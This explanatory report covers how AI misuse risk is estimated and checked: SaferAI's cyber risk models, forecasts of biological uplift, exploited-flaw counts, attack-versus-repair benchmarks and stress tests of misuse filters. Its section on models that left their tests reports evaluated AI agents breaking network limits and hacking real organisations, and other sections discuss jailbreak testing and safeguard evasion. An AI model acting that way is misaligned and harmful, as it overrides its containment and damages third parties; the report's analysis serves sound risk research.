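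The participants saw five Cybench tasks, which had taken the fastest teams between seven minutes and five and a half hours. For each task, they estimated the group's chance of making working malware if that task was the hardest the model could solve. They had seven and a half minutes to read the material and write down an estimate, five minutes to discuss it, and two and a half minutes to revise it.

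| Help available to the group | Chance of completing the malware step | Expected losses, if nothing else changes |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25% | Baseline |
| Models of early 2025 | 30% to 35% | 20% to 40% higher |
| A model that solves all of Cybench | 40% to 65% | 60% to 160% higher |

The last column follows from the formula. Because the terms multiply, raising one of them from 25% to 30% multiplies the total by 30/25, or 1.2, and raising it from 25% to 65% multiplies the total by 2.6.

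"If nothing else changes" is a big assumption. A model that solved every Cybench task would probably also help with phishing and with moving through the network, and might attract new criminals. If AI raised each of the four terms in the formula by 20%, expected losses would roughly double (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). But companies can use the same models to find and fix their weaknesses, which would lower attackers' chance of success.

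The published estimates for the third and fourth tasks come from only five people. SaferAI invited 20 experts and 11 accepted, but two could not attend, two left halfway through, and the researchers excluded the answers of two people who had misread the question. Some participants also said that seeing the tasks in order of difficulty inclined them to raise their estimate each time.

The two groups of experts discussed the tasks separately and disagreed in ways that the averages don't show. Group A argued that many criminal groups have weak technical skills, so a model that could solve hard problems would help them a lot. Group B argued that these challenges are isolated puzzles, while real malware involves many connected problems, and that few criminals know how to get the best out of a model. On the fourth task, the three remaining members of group A gave final estimates of 55% to 60%,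 and the two in group B both gave 33%. The mean of the five is 48%, which is not close to any of their estimates.

Both groups assumed the same capability but disagreed about how well the puzzles represent the criminal's job, so more testing of the model would not have resolved this. Murray and colleagues conclude that building more capture-the-flag challenges won't help, and recommend tests closer to the real task, such as uplift trials. Some of the confusion was also avoidable. Participants asked how well defended the company was, how long the attackers had, and whether the model could solve the task every time or only once. Writing out the full claim before the workshop would have answered these questions.

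Cybench scores have risen a lot since the pilot. Murray and colleagues report that GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks in 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 20% in early 2025. By that autumn, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the 37 tasks Anthropic ran. Models have become much better at hacking since then, as OpenAI's August 2026 warning about Astra suggests, so the pilot's estimates for a model that solves all of Cybench are probably the more relevant ones now.

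### Nine larger cyber models

The ransomware example above is one of nine risk models that SaferAI published in December 2025. They cover attacks ranging from amateurs sending fake invoices to a state's best cyber unit stealing missile designs. The steps in each model come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. SaferAI linked most of the terms to Cybench or BountyBench, a benchmark of real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them.

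Each risk model is a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows running from each quantity to the others that depend on it. Every quantity has a range of possible values, each with a probability. The benchmark result is at the top, with arrows to the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the steps and the damage. Entering a higher benchmark score changes the probabilities for everything below it.

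A Monte Carlo simulation then estimates the range of possible losses by picking a random value for each quantity, multiplying the values, and repeating this thousands of times. Each round uses only one expert's estimates, because an expert who expects many more gangs may also expect many more attempts. Mixing estimates from different experts would make extreme totals look rarer than the experts think they are.

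Estimating harm this way takes a lot of expert time. For the ransomware model, each participant had to give 50 estimates, with a range and a reason for each, and then revise them after a discussion. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who agreed covered only the ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different specialists and had one human expert check for implausible values.

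In seven of the nine scenarios, expected losses were higher with the AI of autumn 2025 than without AI. They rose most, in proportion, in the amateur phishing scenario, where a model can research the victims and write to each one personally. Losses rose further with a hypothetical model that solves both benchmarks. No single term explained most of the increase across the scenarios, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones.

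The two exceptions were state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, where expected losses fell. The simulated experts thought that the AI of the time might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall seems to come from how they expressed uncertainty. For quantities such as the number of gangs, SaferAI uses a distribution whose mean is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

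Suppose the baseline is most likely 10 gangs but could be anything from 1 to 40, which gives a mean of 13.5. If a simulated expert's estimate is that AI makes no difference, with 10 still the most likely number but a range of 5 to 15, the mean drops to 10. Expected losses fall by about a quarter even though the best guess is still 10.

People and simulated experts both estimated the ransomware scenario, so SaferAI could compare them. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their figures for quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the terms are multiplied, so the human experts' estimate of the rise in total losses could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts' estimate. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated estimates may be too low. If so, the results for the other eight scenarios are also too low.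 But the true figures are unknown, and the human experts could equally be too pessimistic.

The human answers were also odd in places. One person gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, and another gave the same answer however hard the benchmark task was. Someone whose estimate is far from everyone else's ought to give a wider range. Some experts did this consistently, but for others the width of the range had almost no connection to how far their estimate was from the rest (the correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8).

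Another weakness is that the method describes a model by the hardest task it can solve, which assumes that the model can also solve every easier task. OpenAI's o3, working through the company's Codex coding tool, found the flaw in five BountyBench tasks, which SaferAI had ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. To convert these results into a single level, SaferAI added the five ranks to get 113, then added ranks from the easiest task upward, stopping before the total passed 113. The first 14 ranks add up to 105, and including the 15th would bring the total to 120. The risk model therefore treats o3 as able to solve tasks 1 to 14 and nothing harder, although it failed 12 of those 14 and solved three harder ones.

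The models also leave out how defenders would respond and assume that attackers can get past any safeguards. Both choices raise the estimated losses. The estimates could also be too low, because the experts were estimating averages and people find it hard to allow for a rare attack that does enormous damage. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They published the numbers so that critics can say which ones they dispute.

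### Forecasting an outbreak

Biological attacks are too rare for a calculation like the ransomware one, because there is no population of attackers to count. The Forecasting Research Institute instead asked people for the overall probability. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. They first asked them to predict the Active Site trial's main result.

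| Share of novices completing the core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median prediction | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median prediction | 8% | 16% |
| Median prediction of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who know the work best, made the least accurate predictions. The groups were so small that the differences between them could be due to chance, but the result is a reason not to assume that specialists can predict how well beginners will do in their field.

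Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does at least $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, this time knowing the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%.

For an outbreak that kills 100,000 people, a drop in annual risk from 0.3% to 0.2% means 100 fewer expected deaths a year. The drop is still tiny compared with the disagreement among the forecasters. In the first survey, the middle half of their answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Their answers were much closer together in the second survey, but by then they had seen one another's predictions as well as the trial, so some of the agreement may be imitation.

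Survey respondents also estimated the risk of an outbreak if the trial were repeated with newer models and 25% of novices succeeded with AI, compared with 5% without it. Their median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so they expected a fivefold uplift in the laboratory to only about double the risk. This is reasonable, because the question covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks, and people other than novices might cause either. For example, if novices accounted for a quarter of the risk and their contribution grew fivefold, the total would double (0.75 + 5 × 0.25 = 2).

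The forecasters did not expect such a result soon. Their median prediction was that 7% of novices with AI would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These figures may be too low. Parry and colleagues note that AI models have beaten most forecasters' near-term expectations on benchmarks, and the reanalysis of the trial found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back.

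### How many alarms would be right

Suppose a regulator screens 1,000 AI models, of which 50 are dangerous. Its test has 90% sensitivity, so it catches 45 of the 50, and 90% specificity, so it wrongly flags 95 of the other 950. Of the 140 flagged models, 45 are dangerous, which gives a positive predictive value of 32%.

| Share of models that are truly dangerous | Alarms that are right | Passed models that are dangerous |
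|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 32% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 69% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 90% | 10% |

When few models are dangerous, most alarms are false, but a pass is quite reassuring. A quick test is then useful for deciding which models need a more thorough one, just as a doctor confirms a positive screening result before starting treatment.

The gain from a second test is easiest to see in odds. If there is 1 dangerous model for every 19 others, the odds that a model is dangerous are 1 to 19 before testing. A dangerous model is nine times as likely as a harmless one to set off the alarm (90% against 10%), so one alarm raises the odds to 9 to 19. An alarm from a second test of the same quality raises them to 81 to 19, which gives a predictive value of 81%.

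A second test adds much evidence only if it goes wrong for different reasons than the first. Two virology quizzes may both give a harmless model a high score because it has memorised published papers, and then the second score adds very little. An uplift trial would be a better second test, because the participants still have to do the work.

These percentages are illustrative. A regulator can't measure a test's sensitivity or specificity without reference models already known to be dangerous or harmless.

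### Why the base rate is so hard to find

The share of models that are dangerous is even less certain. A person either carries two copies of C282Y or doesn't, but whether a model is dangerous depends on who uses it, what they already have and which harm is in question. New models also tend to be more capable than old ones, so even if somebody had measured the base rate for the models of 2024, it would be a poor guide to those of 2026.

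The alternative is to estimate how often the harm itself happens. Murray and colleagues point out that there is little data on harm that anyone can link directly to AI. Biological weapons are a partial exception, because the lack of attacks in recent years sets an upper limit on the risk. But the limit is a loose one. Suppose a certain kind of attack had not happened in 50 years. By the same reasoning as for a model that fails every task, the yearly risk could still be as high as 5.8%:

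(1 − *p*)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 5.8%.

Bringing the upper limit down to 0.3% would take about 1,000 years without an attack. We therefore can't use the historical record to check whether the forecasters were right to say 0.3%, or to change it to 0.2%.

Cyberattacks happen constantly, but researchers can't easily tell how many fail, because criminals boast mostly about the ones that work and victims often keep quiet. SaferAI based its figure of 200 attempts per gang partly on the hours the work takes and partly on the number of known successes divided by an assumed success rate.

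### What expert estimates can replace

Expert estimates are still better than leaving a term out, which usually means tacitly assuming that AI doesn't change it. Experts can also assess cases that trials don't cover, such as state espionage, on which nobody will run a controlled experiment, and hypothetical models that solve tasks no current model can. Murray and colleagues cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which uses structured expert judgement to estimate the risks of nuclear power plants.

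Expert forecasts are a poor substitute for measurement when measurement is possible. The median forecaster expected AI to more than double the novices' success rate, but the trial found no sign that it raised the rate. If a risk model includes a term for laboratory success, the trial's result and confidence interval should replace the forecast. Asking more experts would not have fixed the error, because most of them were wrong in the same direction.

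Estimates are also more trustworthy as ratios than as amounts. If AI raises a gang's chance of success by 30%, expected losses rise by 30% whether there is one gang or 40, but the dollar increase depends on the number of gangs. In the ransomware example, it is about $3 million a year with one gang and $123 million with 40. A safeguard that cost $50 million a year and prevented the whole increase would cost far more than it saved if there were one gang, but would save more than twice its cost if there were 40. A regulator deciding whether to require it would learn more from a better count of the gangs than from another hacking benchmark.

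## Comparing predictions with recorded incidents

A risk estimate is a prediction, so someone should eventually check it against what happens. For example, SaferAI's simulated experts predicted that AI would raise losses in seven of nine kinds of cyberattack. If those losses don't rise, either the estimates were wrong or something prevented the harm. Cyberattacks are the best area for this comparison because so many are on record.

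### Making a prediction that can fail

The prediction "Models are getting better at hacking, so attacks will increase" is almost impossible to refute. It gives no size or date for the increase, and attacks could increase for other reasons. A testable version specifies the capability, what it should change, by how much and by when.

If models can now read a software patch and work out how to attack the flaw it fixes, we would expect attackers to exploit more n-days, which are flaws that already have a patch. We would expect a smaller effect on zero-days, which attackers exploit before a patch is available.

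The measure needs to account for the number of potential targets. If break-ins rise from 200 to 300 a year while the number of firms online doubles, the risk to each firm has fallen by a quarter.

Testing a prediction against recorded incidents also requires a comparison group. A before-and-after comparison alone can't separate AI's effect from everything else that changed in the meantime, and a second group accounts for some of those changes. Suppose attackers exploited 100 n-days and 100 zero-days in the year before a model's release, then 160 and 120 in the year after. The 20% rise in zero-days suggests that n-days would have risen to about 120 without the model, which leaves about 40 attributable to it. This estimate holds only if the model didn't help attackers exploit zero-days and nothing else affected n-days alone.

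Real figures show a similar pattern. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers January 2025 to August 2026. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google recorded 127 exploited flaws in all of 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026. Zero-days rose from about 8 a month to 11. Subtracting these from the monthly totals shows that n-days rose from roughly 3 a month to 7, as the patch-reading prediction would lead us to expect. Google says only that it is "possible" that AI tools are the reason. It offered this explanation after seeing the numbers, so the explanation is weaker evidence than a successful forecast.

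### Twice as many flaws

Publicly reported software flaws usually get a number in a shared catalogue called CVE. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664 a day later, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI.

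VulnCheck also keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, and puts their share of all flaws at about 1.4% in 2026. If the share stays the same while the total number of flaws doubles, the number exploited doubles too. At 1.4%, the 2025 total would give 674 exploited flaws and the 2026 total 1,403.

The share was higher in 2025, when VulnCheck (2026) added 884 exploited flaws to its list, or 1.8% of the total. In 2026 it had added 1,363 by mid-November. The share fell by about a quarter, but the number of exploited flaws rose by 54% even before the year ended.

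The figure of 1,363 needs some caution. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), VulnCheck's own analysis, counted 495 in the first half of the year. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that combines VulnCheck's list with others, had reached 674 by the end of August. Reaching 1,363 would take nearly 700 more in eleven weeks, over three times the earlier pace. Either exploitation surged in the autumn or the larger figure was counted under a different rule.

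| Who counted exploited flaws | 2025 | 2026 | Change in the monthly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck, first half of each year | About 434 | 495 | +14% |
| VulnCheck, to mid-November | 884 (full year) | 1,363 | +78% |
| Google, to August | 127 (full year) | 141 | +67% |
| US government list, to 27 November | 224 | 324 | At least +45% |

The 434 is VulnCheck's 2025 total minus about 450 for the second half, which is estimated from Garrity's growth figure. The last row comes from KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026). All the counts rose, but one row would support a prediction of a 50% rise and another would contradict it. A forecaster therefore has to choose in advance which count to use.

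The shares differ even more. Google found that attackers had exploited 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026, about a sixth of VulnCheck's figure. Part of the gap comes from how the two define the share. Google counts only flaws that were both disclosed and exploited this year, while VulnCheck divides all the flaws newly exploited in a period, including old ones, by the number published in that period. Because exploitation often comes months after publication, VulnCheck's ratio will fall for a while whenever publication speeds up, even if each flaw is as likely to be exploited as before. The ratio could rise again in 2027 without any change in attackers' behavior. Zero Day Clock chooses not to divide the two counts, partly because more organizations can now issue CVE numbers, which increases the number of published flaws.

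Garrity's better measure of attack speed is the number of flaws that attackers exploit within 31 days of publication. There were about 200 in the first half of 2026, 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024, which counts against a prediction that AI would cause a surge of quick attacks by mid-2026. The median time from publication to known exploitation did fall, from 120 days in 2025 to 80, but a large increase in new flaws could cause this even if attackers got no faster, by lowering the average age of the flaws available to attack.

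### Why these counts don't measure harm

The number of published flaws depends mostly on how hard people look for them. Many of the people looking are defenders, and each flaw they find and fix is one less for criminals to use.

The number of exploited flaws is a better measure of harm, but still a rough one. Each flaw counts once, whether attackers tried it on one machine or used it to break into a hundred thousand. Break-ins with stolen passwords may not involve a recorded flaw, and none of these lists records victims or losses. Insurance claims per thousand policies, or days of lost service per thousand hospitals, would be much better tests of a prediction about harm.

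AI-found flaws also don't seem especially likely to be used in attacks. Attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, of the 1,061 flaws that Garrity could attribute to AI-assisted discovery. The 95% interval runs from 0.8% to 2.2%, so the true rate could be somewhat higher or lower than the rate for flaws in general. Google found that half of the flaws probably discovered by AI let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the rest. It thinks this is largely because researchers point their AI agents at sensitive software. Both comparisons cover flaws that AI found, mostly for defenders, and don't measure how often attackers use AI.

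### Models that attack and models that repair

A model that can hack software can also repair it, so a hacking benchmark alone might lead a forecaster to expect too many break-ins. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) tested both abilities on the same flaws. The researchers used five software environments whose flaws had no public description or fix, so a model was unlikely to be able to look up or remember the answer. They had reported some of these flaws privately, and the vendor hadn't yet patched them. Seven combinations of a model and its supporting software each tried to write an attack and a repair, and automatic checks scored both from 0 to 1.

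| Environment | Average attack score | Average repair score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| B | 0.324 | 0.379 |
| C | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| D0 | 0.333 | 0.000 |
| D1 | 0.603 | 0.083 |

Repair scores were higher than attack scores in two environments and lower in three. On 209 flaws that were already public, which score was higher depended on the model. GPT-5.5 succeeded at 201 attacks and 178 repairs. The older GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded at 161 attacks and 175 repairs, but chance could explain the gap between its two scores.

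Some repairs also failed later. Heldt and colleagues found that another attack still worked in 92 of the 524 intervals (18%) in which a defending model had stopped the original attack. In some of these intervals, the defender was still working on the repair, so the failure rate for finished repairs could be different.

The study shows that a forecaster can't predict from an attack score alone whether break-ins will go up or down, because that also depends on how well models repair the same kinds of flaw and how quickly users install the repairs. The scores don't show that AI favours attackers overall, because a repair has to stop the attack and keep the program working, which is a different standard from making one attack succeed. The researchers also chose software they knew well instead of a random sample.

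Releasing a fix can prompt attackers to exploit a flaw before users install the fix. In early 2026 an AI research agent found a serious flaw in remote-access software made by BeyondTrust. According to Greig (2026), in *Google*, one group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within seven.

### Attacks in which AI did the work

Investigators have now documented AI-run attacks in some detail. Markovic (2026) reports in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* that in November Google and its security firm Mandiant described a system that exploited patched flaws without human input. Arghire (2026) adds in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* that state-backed groups and criminals are increasingly using AI in their operations.

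Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives the fullest accounts, covering operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. One was a Russian espionage campaign against more than 20 organizations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The operators used AI throughout, from first searching for targets to sorting stolen data. In another case, suspected members of the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. One member of the group used stolen passwords and access keys to get into most of the victims on record, so a count of exploited flaws would miss many of these break-ins.

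These cases show that attackers can use publicly available models for most stages of a real break-in, which is evidence for predictive validity. Working out how much the models added is harder. Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm is caused with AI than without it, and judges that such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. That judgment is an informed opinion, because nobody could watch the same group attempt the same campaign without AI.

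The report also describes cases without giving the total they were drawn from. Anthropic says that the cases "aren't typical misuse", so a reader can't use them to estimate how common misuse is or whether it is growing.

The attackers in these cases used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, not the newest models in the benchmark table. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards. The cases therefore confirm warnings about models with lower scores but provide very little evidence about the highest-scoring ones.

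### Models that left their tests

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running with reduced safeguards. Heldt and colleagues recount that the agents were looking for the answers to a benchmark when they used previously unknown flaws to get past the limits on their network access and also entered OpenAI's own servers. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and at first reported three incidents in which models reached real organizations' systems. Siddik (2026) explains in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* that the test environment, run by another company, had a live internet connection although the instructions described an offline simulation.

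By September, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google had similar accidents. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

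These incidents are better evidence of capability than a high score on practice challenges, which Reflection admitted lack active defenders and hardened targets. In the incidents, models from four developers got into real systems that nobody had built as puzzles with a known solution.

Siddik points out that the OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures don't establish how often the incidents they describe recur, so they don't provide a success rate. Ten breakouts in twenty tests would be a very different finding from ten in a million. Some of the affected organizations may also have been poorly defended.

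The incidents are also weak evidence about what criminals would do with a model. A developer's test can run a model without its usual safeguards and with plenty of computing power, while a criminal has to get access, choose a victim worth attacking, avoid arrest and turn the stolen data into money. No person chose the victims in these incidents, and the attacks weren't made for profit. The incidents are most relevant to claims about a model acting on its own. They are strong evidence against assuming that a model will stay inside its test, and a reason to judge the test's security separately from the model's score.

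### Five cases in biology

Anthropic's September report also covers five cases of biological research that it considered concerning. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, goes through them:

- A group tied to a military research institute wanted help with a grant application for work on making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more harmful or easier to spread.
- A scientist in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude spent weeks on adapting bird flu to spread between people.
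- A researcher used Claude to write a funding application for altering relatives of smallpox to evade immune defences.
- A state-funded scientist catalogued animal toxins and worked on optimizing them, and described this as a search for medicines.
- A researcher redesigned lethal toxins and asked for deliberately vague descriptions of them.

All five cases involved scientists, several with links to a state, but the largest laboratory trial tested novices, so the cases can't confirm or refute its results. They do suggest that claims about trained researchers need more attention than they have received in the available trials.

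It is unknown whether any of this was weapons work. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that the cases can't establish a link to a state weapons programme. The pathogens are public health problems in parts of the world, and armies study infectious diseases to protect their own troops. Some of the researchers hid their location or used dummy accounts, perhaps for secrecy or perhaps just to get the best tools for their careers. Anthropic was also unsure, and this was part of its reason for withholding names and countries, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

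Two of the five cases concerned funding applications, and improving an application takes writing skill rather than the laboratory skill that virology tests are supposed to measure. So even if the intentions were hostile, these two cases wouldn't show that a high virology score predicts harm.

The cases prove only that some scientists have sought a chatbot's help with research that could support weapons, and that some went to considerable trouble to get it. That is enough to refute the assumption that no trained researcher would bother.

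In a separate 30-day sweep of activity linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions", Anthropic found about 35 biological research efforts. That total is closer to the denominator needed to estimate how common worrying efforts are. Most of the 35 were ordinary civilian science, but Anthropic didn't say how many of the rest were worrying. Reporting that number every few months, using the same search method, would be more informative than publishing another set of striking cases.

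### What incident records miss

The number of incidents on record depends on more than the number of attacks:

recorded incidents = attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × share of successes that someone detects.

A model may raise the first two terms while better monitoring raises the third. If 1,000 attacks succeed every year and investigators go from finding 40% of them to finding 60%, the number of recorded attacks rises by half, from 400 to 600, even though the number of successful attacks hasn't changed.

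The number of recorded incidents depends heavily on where people look. In November, VulnCheck set up decoy computers running OpenEMR, a medical records program with newly published flaws. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports more than 1,000 attacks on them in 23 days, using eight flaws. None of the eight was on the US government's list. Google Threat Intelligence Group also warns that its zero-day counts cover only what it tracks and may change as past incidents come to light. Running the same decoys every year would make comparisons fairer, but would still miss attackers who recognise a decoy.

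Even when investigators find an attack, they may not be able to tell whether AI was involved. In May, Google reported the first criminal zero-day attack code that it believed AI had helped to build. The clues included an invented severity score and textbook-tidy code (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Google had high confidence in its conclusion, and the invented score is hard to explain otherwise. But a more careful criminal would have deleted the score, so attacks identified this way probably leave out those by the most skilled users. Open-weight models make AI use even harder to detect, because criminals can run them privately and the developer never sees the conversations.

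VulnCheck found that much of the AI-written attack code people publish is fake or doesn't work, so counting it may overstate the growth in attacks.

Most of these numbers come from companies with a commercial interest in how they are read. A frightening report can advertise both how powerful Anthropic's models are and how well the company polices them. VulnCheck sells help with deciding which flaws to fix first, so it benefits if customers believe that most flaws don't matter, and Garrity argues that the danger of AI-assisted discovery has been overhyped. Neither company is necessarily wrong. But outsiders can check individual entries in VulnCheck's list, which is free to use, and they can't check Anthropic's conversations with the researchers it banned. That is a good reason to give more weight to evidence like VulnCheck's list and to ask for independent access to evidence like Anthropic's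 conversations.

Catastrophes are so rare that even a complete record of them would not show whether the risk had doubled. If AI raised the annual chance of a major outbreak from the forecasters' estimate of 0.3% to 0.6%, the chance of ten years without one would fall only from 97% to 94%. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* addresses this kind of problem by combining historical cases with expert estimates and comparisons with similar events. Earlier steps, such as attempts to obtain a pathogen, happen more often than outbreaks, so tracking them could show a change in risk sooner.

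Successful prevention can make a correct warning look false. In the May case, the criminals had planned to use the flaw against a large number of victims, but Google told the software's maker about it and the maker fixed it. Because of this, and because the criminals seem to have made mistakes, the record may contain little or no harm from a plan that could have caused a lot.

Medical researchers face the same problem when doctors treat everyone who tests positive for a harmful gene variant, because treatment makes the variant look less dangerous than it is. The UK Biobank figures on haemochromatosis don't have this problem because participants never learned their genotypes. AI researchers have no comparable group unaffected by safeguards. When Anthropic finds no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, the safeguards may have worked, attackers may have found the cheaper models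 good enough, or Anthropic may have missed the misuse.

Counts of blocked attempts would help separate these explanations. Many blocked attempts and few successes would point to the safeguards, while few attempts of any kind would suggest a lack of interest. But attackers who are blocked may go elsewhere, as the chikungunya group did when it took its request to a model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic didn't say whether that model answered.

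## Showing that acting on the result reduces risk

If the chikungunya group got its answer from the second model, Anthropic's block only delayed the group slightly. If that model also refused, or gave worse advice, the block did some good. Researchers have to tell these outcomes apart to establish utility of acting, the AI counterpart of clinical utility.

A worrying result usually leads to one or more of five actions. Any of them can work in tests but fail in use, or work in use without reducing harm if attackers can cause the same harm another way.

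| Action | Does it work in tests? | Does it work in use? | Would the harm have happened anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering requests and answers | How long skilled testers need to get past the filter | How much misuse investigators find on filtered models | Whether blocked users turn to another model |
| Checking who holds an account | How often testers open accounts under false identities | How many banned users return | Whether services without checks offer the same help |
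| Restricting or delaying release | Whether testers can borrow or steal access | Whether outsiders obtain the model | How soon a comparable model comes out |
| Giving defenders early access | How many of the reported flaws are real | How many fixes users install before an attack | Whether someone else would have fixed the same flaws |
| Withdrawing a model | Whether access ends for the people it should | Whether attacks fall, compared with what was expected | Whether the remaining models can do the same work |

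### How much harm a safeguard averts

Suppose a model raises an attacker's chance of success from 25%, the forecasters' figure for criminals making malware without AI, to 32.5%. The developer adds a safeguard that blocks 80% of such users, and half of those blocked switch to an equally good model. Out of 100 attackers, 20 get past the safeguard and 40 switch, so 60 still have a 32.5% chance. The other 40 are back to 25%. The average is 29.5%, which means the safeguard averts 3 of the 7.5 percentage points that the model added:

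points averted = points added × share blocked × (1 − share of those blocked who switch).

The 80% and the 50% are assumptions. Varying them gives:

| Share blocked | Nobody switches | Half switch | 90% switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.8 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| 80% | 6.0 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| 99% | 7.4 | 3.7 | 0.7 |

When 90% of blocked users switch, improving the filter from 80% to 99% averts only about 0.1 points more. A developer could then spend a lot on its filter for almost no public benefit.

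The formula leaves out two possibilities that would increase the safeguard's estimated benefit. First, the other model may help attackers less. If it raises their chance of success only to 30%, the safeguard lowers the success rate by 4 points. Second, some attackers may give up rather than continue without AI. If 10 of the 40 left without a model give up, that prevents another 2.5 successes per 100 attackers, nearly as many as the safeguard averted in the original example. Nobody has good figures for how many attackers give up.

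### Stress tests of misuse filters

Developers test a filter by paying people to try to get past it. If testers get through after 40 hours, the developer still has to work out how many attackers would spend that long. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could turn such results into an estimate of risk.

In this method, specialists write a set of harmful requests that covers one harm pathway. Testers try to get answers from the protected model, and graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards). This gives a curve for each tester of requests answered over time. Banning testers' accounts would interrupt the work, so the developer only tells them when a ban would have happened and adds hours to their total. A separate team works out how many hours to add by trying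 to get new accounts past the identity checks.

The developer then estimates the risk without the model, with the model unprotected, and with the model and its safeguards. Each estimate combines how long the harmful project would take with how long would-be attackers are willing to keep going. For example, if the model saves a novice 100 hours but getting past its safeguards takes 150, the novice would do better without it.

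This method makes much better use of a stress test than reporting the percentage of blocked requests. But its estimates of how long attackers will keep trying come from a survey of specialists, and the specialists who predicted the results of the Active Site trial were not very accurate. The method also covers only novices with less than $30,000, and it works only if the paid testers are at least as good as the attackers at getting past the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues expect safeguards to weaken as more people look for ways around them, so they want developers to keep testing after release and fix the safeguards before the estimated risk crosses a set limit.

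Published tests have found large differences between companies' safeguards. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that removes a model's safeguards for a whole class of harmful requests. Some defences held up well, while testers got past others quickly and cheaply. Protection also varied between kinds of risk. Where testers found no universal jailbreak, the leaderboard gives a minimum cost instead of rating the model as secure.

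Claude Fable 5 had unusually heavy testing. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), private companies and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to jailbreak the model. None of them had found a universal jailbreak by 12 June, three days after the release, though Anthropic expected that somebody eventually would.

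Outside researchers did find a narrower technique. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new filter blocks it in over 99% of cases. That figure can't replace the 80% in the worked example, because it is the share of attempts blocked when attackers use one known technique. The example needs the share of attackers the filter stops, whatever technique they use.

Evidence from actual use is weaker. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable and Mythos, but nobody knows whether that is because of the safeguards.

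### What blocked users can turn to

The easiest substitute to study is the best open-weight model, since anyone can run it without an account and remove its safeguards. Several groups have estimated how far such models trail the best closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured hacking ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used the length of the software tasks models can complete, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used general scores.

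| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking tests, for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Combined hacking scores, for GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of software tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General scores, for Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

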